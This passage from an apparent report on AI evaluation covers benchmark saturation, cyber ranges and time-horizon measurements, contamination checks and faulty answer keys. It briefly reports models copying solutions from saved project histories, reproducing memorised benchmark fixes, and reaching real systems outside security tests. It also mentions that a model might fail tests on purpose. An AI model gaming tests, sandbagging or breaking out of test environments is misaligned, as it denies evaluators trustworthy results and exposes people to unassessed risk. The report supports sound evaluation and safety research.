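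Majumdar's explanation is that some tasks have a lower ceiling because the prompt doesn't settle what the right output is. The paper defines a task's *reliability ceiling* as

*R*\* = *I*(*X*;*Y*) ÷ *H*(*Y*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the prompt, and *I*(*X*;*Y*) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. For an arithmetic problem the prompt removes all of it, so the ceiling is 1. For a poem it can't, since readers want different things. Some of the missing information can be supplied, for example by giving the model a relevant document, but differences in taste remain.

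If this is right, the writing benchmarks could be saturated at 70% or 80%, and waiting for better models won't help. But the plot would look much the same if the scorers rejected good answers, or if the models all shared a weakness that later ones will overcome. Someone has to read a sample of the failures to tell these explanations apart. Failures that a careful human would also call wrong suggest stagnation, while failures that humans disagree about suggest the models are near a real ceiling.

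Akhtar and colleagues found that many leaderboards aren't updated regularly and leave out new models. If developers stop reporting a benchmark, the top five models on its leaderboard may be old ones with widely spread scores, which would make the benchmark look unsaturated. The study's own data has also become dated. By autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis had moved MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and the full Humanity's Last Exam to its list of "Legacy Evaluations", and it now uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index. A firm can retire a benchmark for reasons other than saturation, such as faulty questions, but a low saturation value in 2025 doesn't guarantee a low one in 2026. Akhtar and Reuel warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation are especially vulnerable, because officials often can't update them as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

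### Applying the index to safety tests

Most of the 60 benchmarks test general knowledge, reasoning, coding or language. The few exceptions include AIR-Bench, which is built around risks named in regulations and company policies, and TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness. The study therefore can't show how common saturation is among safety benchmarks, where the rate may well be different.

Agent-based safety tests differ in that they are often small, and a high *S* on a test as small as Cybench mainly shows that it has too few items. At the default setting, the 39 challenges in the Inspect Evals version of Cybench count as about six. If the best model solved 20 and the fifth solved 17, *S* would be 0.93, which is rated "very high", although both models would still fail about half the test. For *S* to fall in the low bin when scores are near the middle of the scale, the first and fifth models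 would have to be 12 challenges apart.

Differences near the ceiling can also matter more for safety. Suppose the MATH-500 scores were the rates at which models refuse dangerous requests. The first model would comply with 4 of 500 requests and the fifth with 9, so the fifth might be more than twice as dangerous, even though *S* is 0.92. With 500 requests, the difference could easily be due to chance, and by the ordinary unpaired formula an evaluator would need about 1,000 before a gap of this size became statistically significant. It therefore makes sense to add more requests before concluding that the models are equally safe.

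The meaning of a near-perfect score also depends on the type of test. If every model scores near 100% on a refusal test, that may be a success, provided the models still answer harmless requests. On a dangerous-capability test, a near-perfect score means that evaluators can no longer rule out that the model has the capability.

### When saturation is good news

Saturation can mean that models have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues call it neutral in itself. It is good news if the benchmark is valid and its top scores are near the real ceiling, but a problem if models score alike only because the test is too coarse to separate them. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly write that saturation doesn't prove a benchmark invalid, but makes a small difference in scores weaker evidence of a real difference in capability.

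A model that scores 95% on a benchmark hasn't mastered it if the remaining 5% are real mistakes, but developers often assume that those errors are faults in the test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this assumption on samples from fifteen older benchmarks regarded as saturated, such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that any model got wrong. They then corrected errors in the answer key and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions.

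On most of the fifteen benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent errors turned out to be faults in the test. But on most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model got everything right. In one question, someone can't find a spoon and stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models wrongly answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee. The method misses faulty questions when all the models agree with the incorrect answer key, so the cleaned benchmarks may still contain some errors.

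Those models date from January 2025, but newer ones have the same kind of problem. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They picked questions where a failure by a leading model would be surprising, so the test exaggerates how often models fail at simple things in general. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four related prompts, and the same five models averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time to get credit for a family.

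That drop is about what random errors would produce. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right with probability 0.97⁴, or about 89%. So the lower figure isn't evidence of an additional weakness, but it is more relevant to someone who plans to use a model for the same simple job many times a day.

The stricter scoring also separates the models more. At the default setting, scores of 96% and 98% on 544 questions give an *S* of about 0.85, which is high. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the five models range from 80.5% to 92.4% on 136 families, and *S* falls to about 0.48, which is moderate. A benchmark can therefore be saturated as a test of whether models *can* do a task and still measure how reliably they do it. An evaluator who has run each item several times can check this without writing new questions.

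### What the transcripts still show

When two models both solve a problem, one might find the answer directly while the other first tries several approaches that fail. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, UK AISI and other institutions, tests whether such differences can reveal which model is more capable when their scores no longer do.

The researchers recreated saturation from past results in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they counted an item as saturated if the three most capable models from the previous half-year had all solved it. They then took each new model's transcripts of correct answers to these items and tried to predict from them how well the model would do on the harder items. The best method used a language model to judge pairs of transcripts against each other. Across 16 models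 from late 2025 and early 2026, its squared prediction error was about one-fifth that of a baseline that used only the scores.

The baseline was fairly weak, though. Every model had a perfect score on the saturated items by design, so the baseline prediction was that each new model would be as capable as the average older one. Since new models are usually better, an evaluator who assumed steady progress might have done well too. Three simpler ways of using the transcripts, such as measuring their length and writing style or grading each one separately, weren't significantly better than the baseline.

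The judge also made errors three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science when it wasn't given the models' reasoning. Many companies keep that reasoning private, so outside evaluators may have trouble using the method on the models that concern them most.

When the researchers repeated the test on earlier periods, the judge failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods for mathematics and science. One failure was in early 2025, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared and the judge underestimated them. Transcripts seem most useful for ranking models that resemble earlier ones, so evaluators still need a hard enough test when a new kind of model arrives.

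## When tests of dangerous capabilities run out

Evaluators can't safely test whether a model could carry out a catastrophic cyberattack by letting it try. They use a stand-in, usually an easier one, such as a small simulated network with weak defences. A model that can't break into that network almost certainly can't break into a well-defended real one, so a low score helps to rule out the danger. If the model scores high, evaluators lose that reason for thinking it couldn't carry out a real attack, but they still don't know that it could, because a real attack involves obstacles that the test leaves out.

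### Ruling a danger in or out

Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model could carry out the real attack. If it could, it would pass the easier test 95% of the time. If it couldn't, it would still pass half the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model could carry out the real attack is then

after a failure: (0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 2%

after a pass: (0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 32%

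A failure is very reassuring, but a pass is only a mild warning. As models improve, even those that couldn't carry out the real attack start to pass the test. If they passed 95% of the time, as often as models that could carry it out, the estimated chance that a model could carry out the attack would stay at 20% whether it passed or failed.

A failure is only reassuring if the evaluator gave the model a fair chance. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a site with industrial equipment. The model had got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so its failure showed little about industrial systems. A month later a newer version of the same model completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. (A model that recognises a test might also fail on purpose.)

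Developers use models' failures on dangerous-capability tests as evidence in *safety cases*, structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024 AISI published a template for "inability" arguments, which try to show that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. When models tie on a leaderboard, readers can look for another test, but when a model passes the test behind an inability argument, the argument loses its main premise. The developer then has to show that safeguards will stop misuse, which takes different evidence.

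This can happen long before the saturation index shows any saturation. If a model succeeds in 3 out of 10 attempts, the inability argument already fails for that model, because an attacker can keep retrying.

### AISI's cyber ranges

A *cyber range* is a simulated network that a model has to attack by itself, planning many steps and recovering from mistakes. AISI turned to ranges because even its hardest capture-the-flag puzzles tested skills one at a time. The puzzles were also becoming easy for models. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

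| Range | What it simulates | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network; 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human | April 2026: Mythos Preview 3 of 10. May 2026: newer version 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Undefended network with industrial equipment | April 2026: not solved. May 2026: newer Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Company network with stronger security and no planted way in | December 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

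In April AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models. It built the Zero Energy range with better security and didn't plant a weak route for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models found their own ways in without human help. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

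The test conditions limit what this result shows. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is right for a capability test but means the results don't describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains two other limits. The range had automated security controls, but no security team was watching and responding, so the test couldn't show whether the models would avoid detection. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. The models had no login credentials but began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. AISI plans to test break-ins from outside and attacks from a foothold separately in the next version.

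Twelve successes in twelve runs mean that the true success rate on this range is probably at least 78% (0.78¹² is about 0.05). But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they don't give the same assurance about other networks. Thesis9 adds that the range is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so a model has fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

Zero Energy is still useful for ranking models. It separates GPT-5.6 Sol from both Astra models, which differ widely from each other in time and cost. It could also still help rule out the danger for a weaker model, but it now counts against an inability argument for the Astra models.

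OpenAI had already given up on that argument. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it wrote that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its safety policy. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI believes its results support the Critical rating of both models.

Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports somewhat different results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses, but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. This is compatible with AISI's finding, because a network can be harder to attack than AISI's earlier ranges without being fully hardened, and the setup error helped the models in AISI's test. A developer relying on either finding alone would need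 to define "hardened".

### Time horizons and the shortage of long tasks

METR, a research nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could act dangerously by themselves, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it, and a model may be much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

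METR pays experts to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 2 hours and *b* is 1, the model has a 50% chance on a two-hour task and an 80% chance on a half-hour one.

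To estimate *h*, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. Suppose a suite's hardest tasks are six ten-hour ones, and the model solves them all. If *b* is 1 and the results are independent, the chance of solving all six is about 1 in 700 for a true horizon of 5 hours, 33% for 50 hours, and 89% for 500 hours. The results make 5 hours very unlikely but barely distinguish 50 hours from 500. They give a lower bound on the horizon but no upper bound, which is a problem when the aim is to show that a model *can't* do something.

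METR's suite reached this state within a year of its introduction:

- In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks.
- In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.
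- In its February progress report, METR (2026) called even the expanded suite "nearly saturated". The interval for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.
- In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical technique that keeps estimates from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed older ones less, as METR (2026) explains. With too few hard tasks, the analyst's choices affect the answer more.
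- In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In August the page's list of updates still ended there.

Longer tasks would help only briefly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that METR's software horizons double about every 4.2 months. If that rate continued, tasks twice as long would keep the suite useful for only another four months. Tasks ten times as long would keep it useful for about 14 months, but at 160 hours each, they would take an expert four working weeks, and METR would need several experts per task to get a reliable average.

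AISI's own set of cyber tasks has the same shortage, with only six that take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with up to 100 million on its ranges, because without the limit success rates are so high that time horizons "become impossible to calculate". The limit makes sense for tracking a trend, since it applies to every model, but the results are a poor basis for ruling out dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can pay for more tokens.

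### What developers rely on now

Developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards in a *system card*. In 2026, models reached the maximum score on several of the cyber tests in these documents. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge it faced, according to *Overview*, an outside summary of its system card. Models took only a little longer to reach the maximum on ExploitBench, which tests whether they can exploit software flaws. The news site The Decoder reports scores of 40% for Claude Opus 4.8, 69% for Mythos Preview and 78% for Mythos 5. GPT-6 Astra then scored 100%.

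When OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with flaws from the previous three months, Astra's score dropped from 100% to 39.0%, according to *GPT-6 Astra* by noze, a technology website. Noze treats the gap as a measure of how much the original score overstated Astra's ability. But the drop alone can't show whether Astra had learned about the older flaws in training or the new ones are just harder.

Models have not yet reached the maximum score on some narrower tests. On Irregular's single-skill challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in two categories but only 52% in evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion is therefore one of the few skills where a low score could still offer some reassurance, but AISI's range without active defenders couldn't test it.

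OpenAI concedes the model's cyber capability, so it relies on evidence about safeguards. It monitors the model's full sequences of actions, including its written reasoning, and has internal and external testers look for jailbreaks. It also reruns earlier jailbreaks to check that they no longer work. This evidence concerns whether attackers can access the capability. Like other safeguard tests, it goes out of date quickly, and it does not apply if someone steals the model itself.

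Written biology questions stopped being reassuring earlier. AISI reported in December 2025 that leading models far surpassed experts on its biology questions, where the experts had averaged 38%. It added that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the help a PhD researcher gives in a laboratory. A model that fails the questions probably couldn't give that help, but leading models no longer fail them.

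Anthropic now relies partly on exercises with experts. Its system card for Mythos 5.2, quoted at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes teams that had 16 hours to complete a difficult scientific task with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was often wrong about which ideas were new or which details mattered.

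These failures are the main reassurance, and they are more informative than a score on written questions. The estimates of time saved are weaker evidence because they come from the opinions of graders and participants. A comparison group without the model would be better evidence. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model is below the threshold for help with novel weapons, but objects that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have put it above. Without a defined cutoff, a series of modest increases may never trigger a decision.

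For AI research, the evidence now comes from the developer's own pace of work rather than from test tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model is far from substituting for Anthropic's researchers, and that internal measures don't show AI doubling the pace of development in a sustained way. According to Mowshowitz, METR later estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated its AI-research threshold as crossed. METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether the true figure is above or below 2.

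METR (2026) also assessed Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR relied mainly on a single task, speeding up the training of a small language model, plus a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy has put less weight on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall risk assessments, according to *Section 2*, a companion to the outside summary of the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists updated thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. These changes may be sensible when the old tests no longer distinguish between models, but "below the threshold" can mean different things in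 two system cards from the same year.

### Comparing the substitutes

No substitute is as cheap and quick as the puzzles and questions that models have outgrown. The costs below are only rough.

| Evidence | Cost and speed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Harder ranges | Months of specialist work to build; then days and a few hundred dollars per run | Whether a model can complete an attack in that environment |
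| Trials with human participants | Many hours of participants' and graders' time; often months in all | Whether people achieve more with the model than without it |
| Expert judgement | Cheap and fairly quick, but needs access to the developer's private information | How several kinds of evidence add up, in a form that outsiders can't easily check |
| Monitoring in use | Continuous work once the model is in use | What users and attackers actually do, after they have started doing it |

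Only the first two can produce a failure that rules out a dangerous capability before release, and both can go out of date quickly. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier trial at RAND, a research institute, in which participants had eight hours to work on hacking puzzles with the help of chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder puzzles.

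The researchers then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, a coding agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and a human stepped in only when a process hung. The test didn't involve novices, so it doesn't measure how much the agent helps people. But if the agent can solve the whole puzzle, a novice who can install it hardly needs other help. Anyone who relied on the 2025 result in spring 2026 would have been badly misled.

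Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders, which cost much more to build. The results would also depend on the defenders' skill, so a model might fail against one team and succeed against another. Evaluators would have to describe the defenders as carefully as they now describe the scaffold.

### Are real targets harder than the tests?

Sceptics argue that public tests make AI attacks look easier than they are. One of their arguments, described by Epoch AI, is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release didn't lead to a catastrophe. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole. Tests that only measure attacks also leave out how AI helps defenders.

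The absence of a catastrophe is fairly weak evidence that models lack dangerous capabilities, because safeguards may have worked and attackers need time to adopt new tools. Tests can also understate what models can do. AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", and its token limits lower scores further. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that during security evaluations in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means.

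In September, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but Martin noted no comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed the rise largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

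So the rise isn't evidence that models can beat well-defended organisations, and the sceptics may still be right about those. But many real networks are poorly defended, and The Last Ones may not have been much easier than attacking one of them. A test that is easier than attacking a bank may be about as hard as attacking a small business, so an evaluator who uses a low score to rule out a danger has to specify the target first.

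## Finding leaked items, wrong answers and outdated concepts

A benchmark that is hard enough to separate the leading models can still rank them wrongly. Its items may have leaked into training data, its answer key may contain mistakes, or the concept it tests may have changed since the benchmark was written. A model may also detect that it is being tested.

### Leaked items

*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close variants, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers collect web text in bulk.

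The easiest precaution is a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters that benchmark authors put in every file of test items. Model developers can search their training data for the string and delete the files that contain it. If a model reproduces the string, outsiders have good evidence that it trained on one of those files. *BetterBench* (2024) advises benchmark authors to include a canary string or encrypt the test files.

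*AgentFairBench* (2026) explains how to check for a match. A program searches the model's output for an exact copy of the 28-character string, ignoring capitals and extra spaces, and then for near copies, since a model may get a character wrong. The same string appears in the public repository and on every unpublished item, so a match alone can't show which of the two leaked. Using a different string for each would have avoided this problem. The paper suggests that the unpublished items must have leaked if the model's developer never had access to the repository, but that is hard to establish when anyone can copy the repository.

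Failing to find a benchmark's canary string is only weak evidence that the benchmark hasn't leaked. Someone who copies a question into a forum post doesn't copy the string with it, and a model can learn from a file without memorising the string. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the method doesn't work against a developer who wants the benchmark in the training data. Many benchmarks also have no canary string. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU among them.

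Another method is to compare a model's score on the old items with its score on new ones of the same kind. GSM1k is a set of school mathematics problems written to match the older GSM8K. A model that does much better on the old set has probably seen it. But the new problems may be harder, and writing them takes a lot of work, so *Excess Separability* recommends setting aside a random share of the items before release. Rewording the old items takes less work, and identifies models that have memorised an answer but can't solve the problem once the names and numbers change.

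A developer can also run an *overlap search*, which looks for passages, such as runs of 13 words, that appear in both the test and the training data. This misses paraphrases and translations, and it requires the training data, which outsiders rarely have. Some researchers try to infer from a model's activations whether it saw an item in training, but this seems to work badly for items that appeared only once or twice. *Excess Separability* cites one such detector that scored 54.0 and 51.9 in those cases, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

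### What reworded items do to scores

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how common reworded test items are in the published training data of Olmo 3. They searched all of the later training data and a 1% sample of the earlier text. For each test item, a program picked out the training examples closest in meaning, and a language model judged whether learning to solve one of them would be enough to solve the test item. By this standard, the data contained duplicates of every problem in MBPP (basic programming exercises) and 76% of those in CodeForces (competition programming tasks).

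Overlap searches found few of these duplicates. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces ones, and all the methods combined removed 0.57% of the MBPP ones. That comparison is a little unfair, because Olmo's developers had already filtered the data and so had probably removed many of the duplicates that such methods can find. But their filter had also missed exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. (They have since fixed this.)

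The 100% figure for MBPP is less alarming than it sounds. One of its problems is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain several such functions.

The researchers then trained Olmo on exact copies or rewordings of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. MuSR is a set of reasoning puzzles.

| Training | Seen half | Unseen half |
|---|---|---|
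| MuSR, no extra training | – | 66.0% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR, rewordings | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| MBPP, no extra training | – | 46.4% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP, rewordings | 55.1% | 53.6% |

These results show that a model can pass a fresh-item check even when much of its score comes from contamination. An evaluator who compares old items with new ones of the same kind sees only the gap between the last two columns. That gap is 14 points for exact copies of MBPP, which would be easy to notice. For MuSR it is less than a point, even though the training had raised the score by about 20 points.

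The researchers then tested a more realistic level of contamination. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, and put rewordings of 125 MuSR puzzles into a set of 10,000 training examples at that rate. Three small models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 puzzles than the same models trained on ordinary examples alone.

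Calling this "realistic" is debatable, because the rate comes from MBPP's very common exercises and the researchers found no MuSR-like puzzles in Olmo's data. Part of the gap for Olmo arose because the model trained on ordinary examples got worse. Some of the gains may also reflect real skill, since training on reworded MBPP exercises raised Olmo's score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55% to 67%.

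Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field alongside the main one. If a new model improves on only one, contamination is a likely explanation.

### Wrong answers

A question may have the wrong answer in the key, omit necessary information, or have several reasonable answers. MMLU is the classic example. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 audit by Gema and colleagues that found errors in 6.49% of all MMLU questions and in 57% of the virology questions it analysed.

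Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong key, *a* a model's accuracy on the sound questions, and *g* how often it gives the wrong answer that the key expects. Then

score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *g*

If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores 95%. Evaluators should be suspicious of a higher score. To reach 97%, even a model that answers every correctly keyed question correctly would have to match 40% of the wrong keys, perhaps because it has memorised them.

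Wrong keys can also reverse a ranking. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong. Model A answers 97% of the sound questions correctly and never matches a wrong key, so it scores 0.95 × 0.97, or 92.2%. Model B answers only 94% of the sound questions correctly but has seen the key and matches 80% of the wrong answers. It scores 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 93.3%, so the worse model scores higher. At this error rate, a true lead of up to about 5 points can disappear. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of a database benchmark in which correcting the questions and reference answers changed the ranking of methods.

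Newer and harder benchmarks can have far more errors than MMLU. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, from undergraduate to research level, written and vetted by experts. In January 2026 its maintainer, Epoch AI, found faults in two problems from the hardest tier, as *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records. One fault was in the grader, and after correcting it Epoch AI gave credit to five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. In May an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update of 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

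Epoch keeps nearly all of these problems secret, which protects against leaks but means that few outsiders can spot a mistake. It is unclear whether secrecy also delays saturation, because the study of 60 benchmarks included only four private ones.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Experts and models approved 668 questions without changes, experts repaired another 1,143, and 689 remained uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong.

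This doesn't mean that 73% of the original answers were wrong, because the reviewers were deliberately cautious and some repairs changed only the worked solution. Models also helped with the checking and suggested repairs, which may have shifted the new answer key towards answers that models tend to give. The experts made the final decisions, but this shift could still explain part of the rise in scores.

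An audit can be faulty. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes one that changed the formatting of questions to test whether scores would change. On TruthfulQA and on BBQ, a test of social bias, none of the formatting changes reached the model, because the scorer built its prompts with different code. Steady scores would have wrongly suggested that formatting makes no difference. The authors caught and fixed the fault. Auditors can easily avoid it by printing the prompt the model receives before and after the change.

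### The SWE-bench Verified case

SWE-bench, released in 2023, turns real software bugs into tasks. A model gets the code of one of 12 open-source Python projects and a description of a problem, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. Some tests check the fix, and others check that nothing else broke. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported scores on it for nearly every major model.

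By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, investigates whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

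- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that the description never mentioned. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. One task described a single bug in a mathematics function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
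- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If all of them were impossible to pass honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. Because OpenAI selected tasks that o3 had trouble passing, its audit was also unlikely to find tests that accept bad fixes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* cites a project that found such cases in the original SWE-bench by adding more tests.

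OpenAI also found signs that the tasks had been in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a new setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included approximately the software version that had introduced that setting.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task and its fix from the task's ID alone.

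This is strong evidence of some exposure in all three models, but weaker evidence of how much the exposure raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples and no overall rate. GPT-5 could also see the answers while it asked the questions, so it could have given them away, though OpenAI used a second model to check for that. And because the code comes from popular public projects, a model could have learned a fix from the project itself without seeing the benchmark, which still spoils the test.

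OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected models' exposure to the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting these scores, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended using SWE-Bench Pro until better tests were available.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a panel of engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

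Models can still pass some broken tasks, however. The best model's score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Tests that let incomplete fixes through could explain about 30 of these. In the others, the model must have met requirements that were unstated, too strict or misleading, either by guessing well or by knowing the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after it found some models copying solutions from the projects' saved histories. These histories were in the test environment, so the models didn't need to remember the solutions.

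OpenAI didn't name another successor. Artificial Analysis now uses Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0 for the coding part of its index. Epoch AI labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed". In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail with its audit results, its checks for leaks, the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset. An audit trail would have helped here, because two successive standard tests became popular before anyone published how many of their tasks were faulty.

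### Concepts that change

An item can be correct when its author writes it and wrong a few years later. This can happen through *concept shift*, a change in what a tested idea means. Hate speech is an obvious case. "Gammon" used to mean only ham, but in Britain it became a political insult. A benchmark written before the change doesn't test whether a model recognises the insult, and may even mark a model wrong for objecting to it.

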